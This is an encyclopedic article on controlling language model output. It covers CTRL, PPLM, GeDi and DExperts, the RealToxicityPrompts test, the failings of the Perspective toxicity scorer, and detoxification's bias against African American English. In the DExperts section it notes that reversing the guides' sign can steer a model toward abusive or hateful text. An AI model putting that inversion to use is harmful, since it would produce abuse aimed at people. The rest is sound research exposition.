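# Trained and zero-shot control of language model output: GeDi, DExperts, Quark and the methods that followed

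## How language model output is controlled and how control is measured

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to continue a text so that the result has or avoids a chosen property, called an attribute. An attribute may be a topic, a positive or negative sentiment, or toxicity, which roughly means rude and abusive language. The task drew wide attention from 2019 on, when models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 began to generate fluent English but also produced abusive text because they had learned from web pages. In response, some researchers trained a small classifier, a pair of small models, or the language model itself for each attribute. Others used only prompts, with no additional training. These approaches differ in how much control they achieve, and at least as much in what they require before they can be used.

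### From logits to text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes them from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, usually 1. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

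Much of the research on control is about finding what to add to a model's logits. In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the model gives "fine" a logit of 2, "dull" a logit of 1 and "superb" a logit of 0 after the words "The film was". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the logit of "superb" multiplies its odds against each of the other tokens by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. This makes "superb" as likely as "fine" without retraining the model.

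Most systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, the usual method in the experiments below, keeps only the most probable tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

### Where control can enter

The easiest way to control a language model's output is to change the prompt. Decoding-time control instead changes the computation of the base model (the model to be controlled) while it generates, but leaves its weights as they are. GeDi does this with a small classifier that scores every next token, and DExperts does it by adding and subtracting the outputs of small fine-tuned models. A small trained model used this way is called a guide, and a number called the control strength sets how far it may move the base model's probabilities. Further training can also build control into the weights, as in Quark, which fine-tunes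 the whole model against a scorer.

Zero-shot control uses no labelled examples of the attribute and no training for it. An example is a prompt that asks for a cheerful review. The method still depends on training data, but developers collected that data earlier and for all attributes at once. A model can respond to the word "cheerful" only because its pretraining text contained cheerful writing and descriptions of it as cheerful. It treats the prompt as a request largely because of instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use "zero-shot" more loosely in *GeDi*, applying it to new topics after training on four others, which the definition above excludes.

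Who can use a control method depends on what it requires. It may need labelled text or a scorer, which is a program that grades outputs automatically. It may need training compute, which the developer uses once per attribute, or extra compute for every token the operator generates. Any method that combines two models' logits entry by entry also needs the models to share a vocabulary, so that entry 4,012 stands for the same piece of text in both. Methods that change the weights need access to them, and methods that change the logits must at least be able to read them, which commercial services often prevent. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied their method to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 highest log probabilities at each step.

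### CTRL and PPLM, the starting point in 2019

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built control into a language model from the beginning. They put a control code in front of every training sequence, naming the source of the text: Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, Amazon reviews. The model thus learned the probability of a text $x$ given a code $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

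and a user could choose the code when generating. With the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, CTRL wrote about a scream and a spider; with the code for reviews, it wrote about a kitchen knife and gave it a rating of 4.0.

CTRL's codes took little work to obtain because they came with the text, but training the 1.63-billion-parameter model took 140 GB of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. CTRL's vocabulary, at roughly 250,000 tokens, was also about four times the usual size, so its logits do not correspond to those of GPT-2. A code also brings in other features of the domain it came from. Liu and colleagues gave CTRL the reviews code with a rating of 5.0 and asked it to continue neutral prompts from the open web. A sentiment classifier rated 61.8% of the continuations positive, against 50.0% for GPT-2 with no control. They attributed the weak result to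 training on Amazon reviews, which did not generalize to other kinds of text. Krause and colleagues add that codes are less useful for specifying what a model should *not* write.

PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), instead leaves the language model unchanged and attaches a tiny attribute model to it. The method is based on Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. The language model already supplies $p(x)$, the probability of the text, so the attribute model only has to supply $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has attribute $a$. The attribute model can be either a bag of words, which is a hand-written list of topic words with no trained parameters, or a one-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The bag of words meets the definition of zero-shot control, although somebody has to write the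 list and the method needs full access to the language model's internals.

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, stores a set of internal vectors for the tokens it has already processed, and its next prediction depends on the past only through that store, $H_t$. For every new token PPLM first runs the language model forward and computes how probable the attribute is. It then runs backward to get the gradient, the direction in which a small change to $H_t$ would raise that probability, and moves the store that way:

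$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ adjusts the scaling. After 3 to 10 such updates, the model runs forward once more from the altered store and produces new logits. These updates alone would soon produce text that scores well with the classifier but reads badly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize drift from the original distribution and blend the new probabilities with the old ones before drawing a token.

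PPLM worked unevenly on a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Human judges found 11.1% of the unmodified model's passages on topic, compared with 46.9% of PPLM's. For sentiment, the gradient updates raised accuracy from 19.3% to 39.6%, but sampling several passages from the unmodified model and keeping the one with the best classifier score did as well, at 41.5%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 73.7%. The updates alone also lowered the judges' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

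PPLM's running cost became its reputation. Each update is a forward and a backward pass, and the method repeats them for every token. Besides Krause and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, also timed it:

| Measured by | Base model | Unit | PPLM | Base model alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | one token | 3.116 s | 0.060 s | 52 |
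| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | continuation of up to 20 tokens | 25.39 s | 0.094 s | 270 |
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | continuation of up to 20 tokens | 14 s | 0.2 s | 70 |

The ratios disagree mostly because the base models ran at different speeds. Per token, GPT-2 Large in the second row was about 13 times faster than GPT-2 XL in the first, while PPLM's speed differed by a factor of only 2.5. All three ratios are large. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would have taken one graphics card 73 days. They tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts instead.

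### The RealToxicityPrompts test

That workload of 25 continuations per prompt comes from Gehman and colleagues, whose test later work on detoxification widely adopted. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut every sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives each one a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

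$$\text{average maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right].$$

The toxicity probability is thus the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

Both numbers describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they can be high even when a model is rarely toxic. A model that wrote something toxic 2.6% of the time on every prompt would have a toxicity probability of 0.48, which is GPT-2's figure on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, GPT-2's figure was 0.88. Simple remedies did little. Banning a list of swearwords lowered the figure on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Further pretraining on non-toxic web documents, called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), lowered it to 0.23.

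PPLM scored lowest, at 0.17, but it is slow, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to fail. Plain GPT-2 scored 0.48 with 25 continuations, which implies a score of at least 0.23 with 10. Some of PPLM's improvement is therefore real, and some may come from the shorter test. Liu and colleagues later ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations and found almost no improvement, with a score of 0.518 against 0.520 for the model alone. They had retrained the classifier for the larger model and chosen the settings on a sample of twenty prompts. Poor settings may explain the failure, since PPLM's slowness makes it hard to tune.

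Lower toxicity is worthless if the text falls apart, so the test includes two checks. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text of $n$ tokens is to a reference model, for which Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Researchers treat low perplexity as an imperfect sign of fluency, because dull, repetitive text also scores low and a few extreme values can dominate the mean. When Liu and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment, PPLM had a perplexity of 142, compared with 29 for GPT-2. They attributed PPLM's poor fluency to occasional continuations with extreme perplexity. Researchers also count the distinct n-grams (single words, pairs and triples) in a prompt's continuations and divide each count by the length of the text to get Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3. This detects methods that lower toxicity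 by producing the same harmless sentence 25 times.

### Faults of the toxicity scorer

All the toxicity figures depend on Perspective, and RealToxicityPrompts reports the first evidence of its reliability. Three of the paper's researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective does worse on machine-written text, which is what the test uses it to score.

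Perspective and similar classifiers also systematically overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English. A detoxification method can therefore improve its score in part by making the model avoid mentioning these groups or writing in this dialect. The test can also underrate toxicity because it scores the continuation without its prompt, so it can miss a phrase that is offensive only as the ending of that particular sentence.

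Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues held that Perspective's makers had calibrated the scores, so that one could interpret them as probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, a mixture found in no real body of text. These claims can both be true, but a score calibrated on that mixture is not the probability that a GPT-2 continuation is toxic, and the threshold of 0.5 is a convention.

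Hartmann and colleagues also object to circularity, since the same instrument supplied training labels and then graded the systems trained on them. They cite DExperts as an example, but Liu and colleagues trained their guides on comments labelled by human annotators. Those comments came from a Jigsaw competition, however, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity still shaped both the training labels and the evaluation.

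The most damaging fault for anyone comparing methods is that Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API model without announcing every change. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. They also rescored published continuations, and the average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, dropped from 0.332 to 0.236 on the same text. UDDIA's published comparison had reused the older methods' scores from Liu and colleagues, which gave UDDIA an unfair advantage. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, and DAPT looked better.

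Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring all available continuations together with Perspective whenever a new method enters the comparison, but this will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, with no new access requests after February 2026 and no support for moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 existing datasets, which preserves a record but doesn't provide a way to score new model output after the shutdown. They judge that no available classifier yet has both a fixed version and a clearly stated definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and inherits its notion of toxicity.

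The GPT-2-era results will therefore stay roughly as they are. Where one team scored several methods at the same time, the differences between them are still usable evidence, though DAPT's shift shows that they aren't perfectly stable. Differences between numbers from separate papers were already doubtful, and from January nobody outside Google will be able to check them by rescoring the old texts with Perspective.

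## GeDi: a small classifier that scores every next token

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", rates all candidate tokens with two forward passes through a smaller second model, avoiding PPLM's repeated passes through the base model. Krause and colleagues, then at Salesforce Research, released it as a preprint in September 2020 and published a revised version in 2021. The two versions train the smaller model differently and report different experiments, so it matters which version a result comes from.

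### Two passes instead of fifty thousand

In principle, an ordinary text classifier can steer a language model. The classifier scores the text so far with each candidate next token added, and the program favours the tokens that score well. But each candidate needs its own forward pass through the classifier, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so generating one token would take about 50,000 passes.

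GeDi avoids this by using a language model as the classifier. The guide is a class-conditional language model, trained like CTRL on texts with a code in front. The code here is a label, so positive film reviews start with one code and negative reviews with another. The trained guide gives the probability of a text under either code, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the code given the text:

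$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar c\}} P(c')\,P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is the wanted code, $\bar c$ the unwanted one, and $P(c)$ the prior, which is one half when the training classes are balanced.

GeDi needs relatively little computation because a single forward pass of a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. One pass with the wanted code and one with the unwanted code supply all the new numbers in the formula for the whole vocabulary. The program has kept the probabilities of the earlier tokens from previous steps, so it only has to multiply and divide the numbers for each candidate token. According to Krause and colleagues, a standard classifier built on the same network would need more computation by a factor of half the vocabulary size, or about 25,000 for GPT-2.

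Comparing the two codes also removes much of what the guide learned about its training domain. In a toy example from the paper, a guide trained on film reviews scores the next word after "The party was". It gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so the class probability is 0.9. It gives "cinematic" 0.2 under both codes, more than any other word shown, but the class probability is 0.5. The bias towards film vocabulary cancels out, leaving the difference between praise and complaint.

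### Weighting, length and filtering

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the class probability, raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_\theta(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets the control strength. At 0 the base model is unchanged, at 1 the formula is Bayes' rule applied to the base model, and higher values steer more strongly than Bayes' rule. GeDi adds $\omega \log P_\theta(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})$ to each token's logit. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this term acts as a penalty, which is largest for tokens that suit the unwanted class.

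An invented example with two tokens, equal priors and $\omega = 2$ shows the whole calculation:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Guide, wanted code | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Guide, unwanted code | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Class probability | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Class probability squared | 0.0625 | 0.444 |
| Base model × squared class probability | 0.0375 | 0.178 |
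| After rescaling | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Guidance makes B much more likely than A, reversing the base model's ranking. The guide gave both tokens low probabilities, but it affects the result only through the ratio of each token's probabilities under the two control codes.

On longer texts, the plain version of Bayes' rule breaks down. Krause and colleagues illustrate the classifier, in a post for Salesforce, with the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" The guide's loss, which is the negative log probability, averages 2.4 per token under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. Over the sentence's eight tokens the gap adds up to 4, which means odds of about 55 to 1 and a class probability of 0.98. After a whole paragraph like this the probability would be so close to 1 that no single token could change it, and all candidates would get the same score. This happened in practice, so GeDi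 takes the $t$-th root of each text's probability, where $t$ is its length so far:

$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{1/t}}{\sum_{c'} P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c')^{1/t}}$$

The example sentence now scores 0.62, and a longer text with the same average gap would too. The drawback is that each new token counts for less as the text grows. If the fiftieth token of an otherwise neutral text is three times as probable under the wanted code as under the unwanted one, its class probability is only about 0.505. This helps explain why Krause and colleagues used such large exponents: 30 for sentiment and for detoxifying GPT-2, and 150 for topics. An exponent of 30 raises that fiftieth token's probability by about 39% relative to a neutral token's.

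GeDi also filters the candidates by ranking them by class probability and keeping them from the top down until their weighted probabilities $P_w$ add up to at least $1-\rho$. It sets the probability of the rest to zero. With $\rho = 0.7$, the setting for sentiment, GeDi keeps token B in the table and removes A, because B's $P_w$ of 0.83 already exceeds the threshold of 0.3.

The published version tests filtering and weighting separately, with settings chosen to give similar perplexity. Filtering alone gave 95% of texts the intended sentiment, and adding weighting raised this only to 96%. Weighting alone reached 86%. Weighting mattered more for detoxification, where a classifier found 24% of texts toxic with filtering alone, 13% with weighting alone and 8% with both.

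### Training the guide

The guide in the main experiments is GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on labelled text. Its basic objective is the generative loss, the usual language-modelling loss with the code $c^{(i)}$ in front of each of the $N$ texts:

$$L_g = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{<t}^{(i)}, c^{(i)}\big)$$

Minimizing $L_g$ makes the guide good at predicting the text of each class, but not necessarily at telling the classes apart. Grammar and subject matter account for most of what makes a token predictable, and they are often the same in both classes. In the preprint, Krause and colleagues therefore add a discriminative loss, which penalizes the guide when Bayes' rule gives a low probability to a text's true label:

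$$L_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(c^{(i)} \mid x_{1:T_i}^{(i)}\big), \qquad L = \lambda L_g + (1-\lambda) L_d$$

For this loss, GeDi computes the class probability from $P_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid c)^{\alpha/T}$. The scale $\alpha$ is learned during training and determines how strongly a given difference in average log probability favors one class over the other. A learned bias for each class can replace the prior. The discriminative part makes the predictions under the two codes differ more, while the generative part keeps the guide usable as a language model. The weight $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between classification accuracy and the guide's perplexity.

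The discriminative loss helped only in some tasks. On news topics, it raised the share of texts that a classifier assigned to the intended topic from 61% to 74%. In detoxification, the guide trained with the generative loss alone did slightly better, with a mean toxicity rating of 1.13 against 1.17 for $\lambda = 0.6$. The published version drops the discriminative loss and still reports strong control, so GeDi does not depend on it.

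### Sentiment in book text

To find out whether a guide trained on film reviews could control other kinds of writing, Krause and colleagues took 50 prompts from the openings of book chapters. They compared GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with and without a guide, and they also let the same guide write the continuations itself. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much it resembled a book. The table shows the results for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here with a penalty on repetition:

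| Method | Positivity, positive target | Positivity, negative target | Book-like, positive target | Book-like, negative target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no control | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 3.73 | 2.15 | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.70 | 2.57 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| The guide as generator | 3.13 | 2.30 | 3.18 | 2.70 |
| CTRL | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 3.59 |

When the guide generated text itself, annotators judged 61% of its samples to resemble film reviews (55 to 65% in the preprint). One prompt describes a woman called Tracy inviting visitors to sit down in her office, and the guide's continuation soon praises Jennifer Aniston's acting. When the same guide steered GPT-2 XL, fewer than 5% of samples resembled reviews. The guide's weights and training data were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that contrasting the codes removes the training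 domain's influence.

GeDi and PPLM controlled positive sentiment equally well, and GeDi controlled negative sentiment better. With nucleus sampling, GeDi was better at both. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because PPLM's classifier was trained on a different set of film reviews. Krause and colleagues had struggled to get equally strong results from PPLM with GeDi's training data and switched datasets on the advice of PPLM's developers.

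Steering towards negativity also reduced fluency from 4.35 to 4.06 with greedy decoding and raised perplexity from 13.8 to 26.7 with nucleus sampling. Steering towards positivity did not reduce fluency. An independent evaluation, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026), reran GeDi on four other sets of prompts and still found the intended sentiment in 91.2% of texts.

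### Detoxification

For detoxification, the guide was trained on online comments that Jigsaw's annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Dathathri and colleagues had trained PPLM's single-layer classifier on the same kind of data. In the first experiment, human judges rated continuations of 100 provocative prompts from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (clearly toxic). GeDi lowered GPT-2 XL's average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17. The average rating for linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

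The published version uses a different set of 100 prompts, chosen because they look harmless but often lead GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. With nucleus sampling, annotators found 49% of GPT-2 XL's continuations toxic, compared with 30% for PPLM and 16% for GeDi. With greedy decoding, PPLM and GeDi were about the same, at 28% and 27%, compared with 60% for GPT-2 XL.

Krause and colleagues also tested GeDi on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampling 10 continuations per prompt instead of the standard 25. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.25 to 0.04 for non-toxic prompts, but only from 0.98 to 0.89 for toxic ones. The guide reweights the base model's likely continuations, and after an abusive prompt many of those are abusive.

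The most serious objection to GeDi's detoxification is that it makes a model worse at modeling African American English than White-Aligned English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2 Small guide, applied it to GPT-2 Medium and measured the guided model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on equivalents in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Without control, perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets. As they raised $\omega$, the ratio rose to almost 400.

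That ratio exaggerates the damage to generated text. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives even a few of the observed words a tiny probability, and a high exponent is meant to make some words that unlikely. At the default exponent of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues had to use 0.3 for their main comparison.

GeDi also did poorly in Xu and colleagues' human evaluation, which doesn't have this problem. Annotators saw one continuation from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified model, and more than 80% found GeDi's less faithful to the topic of the prompt. On prompts in African American English, they preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often as on the other prompts. Krause and colleagues had asked their annotators about toxicity and fluency but not about staying on topic, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues attribute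 part of the loss in quality to training on online comments and testing on tweets.

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the dialect and the names of minority groups appear too often in the toxic class. GeDi's central idea, contrasting two codes, cancels only what the two classes have in common, such as film vocabulary in good and bad reviews. Because the dialect is more common in the toxic class, the guide penalizes it along with the insults. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of bias in the other detoxification methods they tested.

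### Topics from a single keyword

With more than two classes, a class no longer has an obvious opposite, so GeDi turns the task into a yes-or-no question. The guide trains on news stories that follow either the word "true" and the name of the story's topic or the word "false" and the name of a randomly chosen wrong topic, equally often. During generation, "true" is the wanted code, "false" is the unwanted one, and the text starts with the topic name. Because the guide learns whether a word describes a text, a user can also enter a word that was never a topic name in training.

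In one sample, GeDi used the keyword "fire" to guide GPT-2 XL from the prompt "In a shocking finding", and the model wrote about fire crews that someone had deliberately set on fire. With "space", it described a mysterious object orbiting Proxima Centauri. With "history", it produced a muddled account of an English king at the battle of Bosworth that was on topic but largely false, as GeDi controls the subject of a text but does not affect its accuracy.

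The preprint speaks of training on four topics and the published version of three, because they describe different experiments. The dataset has four classes of news: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In 2020, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on all four and tried other keywords. For the published version, they trained four guides on three classes each and tested each guide on the class it had missed. This let them measure success with a classifier that knew all four:

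| Topic | GPT-2 XL, no control | GeDi, topic left out of training | GeDi, topic included |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 30% | 72% |
| Sports | 6% | 62% | 91% |
| Business | 4% | 36% | 55% |
| Science and technology | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| Average | 25% | 53% | 75% |

The new keywords clearly worked, but on average they gave a little over half the improvement that training on the topic did. The effect varied greatly by topic. It was large for sports but very small for world news, perhaps because "world" describes foreign affairs only vaguely. When the guides generated text directly from the new keywords, the average was 25%, no better than GPT-2 XL without any control.

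Krause and colleagues think the ability comes from pretraining. The guide starts as GPT-2 Medium, which has already learned from web text how words such as "fire" and "climate" relate to other words. Fine-tuning on a few topics teaches it to use this knowledge to match a keyword with a text. They cite earlier research in which generative classifiers recognized unseen topics through word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network.

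The preprint's keywords were single tokens, and they worked well on short, neutral prompts but less well on longer ones. A likely reason is that a long prompt has already established the topic. If the base model gives words about fire almost no probability, even a large exponent can do little to make them likely. The published test also used short prompts, of about 30 characters, so it doesn't show how much control weakens as prompts get longer.

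Control by keyword is partly trained and partly zero-shot. GeDi must first be trained on labelled news stories, but a user can then steer it to a new topic, such as fires, with one word, even though no stories were labelled for that topic. Instruction tuning is similar, in that training on some tasks lets the model follow requests for others. Krause and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already write on a topic when prompted with "Write an article about sports:", but they argue that such a prompt also specifies the form of the text, whereas GeDi's keyword specifies only the topic.

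### Running GeDi on a larger model

GeDi needs text labelled as wanted or unwanted to train the guide. Krause and colleagues report that training takes several hours on one graphics card. GeDi uses only the base model's next-token probabilities, not its weights or internal vectors. The guide and the base model must share a vocabulary.

Adding GeDi raised GPT-2 XL's time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, still less than a thirtieth of PPLM's. The guide adds the same amount of computation whatever the size of the base model, so the relative slowdown is smaller for larger models. Krause and colleagues also tried replacing the guide with a recurrent network small enough to score every candidate token separately, but only 73% of the resulting texts had the intended sentiment, compared with 96% for GeDi.

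The published version includes a test on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the guide. GPT-3 uses the same tokens as GPT-2, so the guide could score them. Krause and colleagues reweighted the 100 tokens whose log probabilities OpenAI's API returned, gave every other token a probability of zero, and raised the exponent to 90 to compensate for the shorter list. PPLM could not run through the API.

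On the 100 provocative prompts, GeDi reduced the share of toxic continuations from 57% to 21%, and the drop in fluency from 4.32 to 4.23 was not statistically significant. On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the improvement was again much smaller, from 79% to 69%. The API couldn't apply the guide while it generated a passage, so the program had to request one set of probabilities, choose a token, add it to the prompt and send the longer prompt back. A continuation of 100 tokens therefore took 100 requests.

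## DExperts: adding and subtracting small fine-tuned models

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", combines the logits of several language models directly, without the class probability that GeDi uses. Liu and colleagues, who published the method in August 2021, fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted attribute. At every step, DExperts adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's.

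Fine-tuning on abusive text raises the probability of words that lead towards abuse, including words that are harmless in themselves and that a list of swearwords would miss. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed".

### The formula and how it differs from GeDi's

Let $z_t$ be the base model's logits for the next token, and $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ those of the expert and the anti-expert. DExperts draws the token from

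$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the control strength, and at 0 the base model is unchanged. All three models must share a vocabulary.

A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. With this substitution, the expression inside the softmax becomes $\log P + \alpha \log P^+ - \alpha \log P^-$ plus a constant. Softmax takes the exponential and rescales, which removes the constant and leaves a product:

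$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the two-token example used for GeDi, token A was a third as probable under the wanted code as under the unwanted one, and token B was twice as probable. If an expert and an anti-expert give the same probabilities as the two codes, DExperts with $\alpha = 2$ multiplies A's base probability of 0.6 by 1/9 and B's 0.4 by 4, which gives 0.067 and 1.6. After rescaling, A has probability 0.04 and B has 0.96. GeDi, also with an exponent of 2, gave A a probability of 0.17.

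The gap comes from how each method uses the ratio of wanted to unwanted probability, $r$. With equal priors and a single token, GeDi's class probability is $r/(1+r)$, so the base model's probability is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^{\omega} \text{ in GeDi}, \qquad r^{\alpha} \text{ in DExperts.}$$

If a token strongly suits the unwanted class, $r$ is close to zero and $1+r$ is close to 1. At equal exponents the two factors are then nearly equal, so both methods suppress bad tokens by about the same amount. They differ on good tokens because GeDi's factor cannot exceed 1. With an exponent of 2, GeDi multiplies a token with $r = 10$ by 0.83 and one with $r = 100$ by 0.98, while DExperts multiplies them by 100 and 10,000.

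GeDi's length correction adds to the difference between the methods, because it reduces the effect of each new token as the text grows. DExperts compares only the probabilities of the next token. If a token is three times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert, $\alpha = 2$ multiplies its weight by nine at any position, whereas GeDi raised the weight of such a token by only about 39% at the fiftieth position.

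A negative $\alpha$ swaps the two guides' roles. Liu and colleagues used this to steer towards negative sentiment with the guides they had trained for positive sentiment. In the same way, a pair of guides trained for detoxification can make a model more abusive, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could be used to generate hateful text.

### Why the base model's nucleus comes first

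Because the factor has no upper limit, it can make a rare token far too likely. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 1 in 100,000, the expert gives it 1 in a million and the anti-expert 1 in a billion. All three probabilities are tiny, and the difference between the expert and the anti-expert is probably noise. But the ratio between those two is 1,000. Squaring it and multiplying by the base model's probability gives the token a weight of 10, which is probably more than the weight of all the sensible tokens combined.

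Liu and colleagues cut the nucleus from the base model's distribution before adding the guides' difference. Cutting it afterwards would not help, because the nonsensical token would already be at the top of the list. With a threshold of 0.9, they set the logits of all tokens outside the nucleus to minus infinity, so that adding the guides' finite difference cannot bring those tokens back. They then sample from the result with no further cut.

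The drawback is that the guides can only select among continuations that are already likely under the base model, a constraint that also limited GeDi after abusive prompts. Liu and colleagues measured detoxification only on non-toxic prompts.

### Detoxifying GPT-2 Large and GPT-3 Ada

For the toxicity guides, Liu and colleagues used comments from a Jigsaw competition. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic if none had. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on these comments, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, and used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large with $\alpha = 2$. The test had 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations for each:

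| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert as generator | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.125 | 0.307 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
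| DExperts, small guides | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 | 0.83 |

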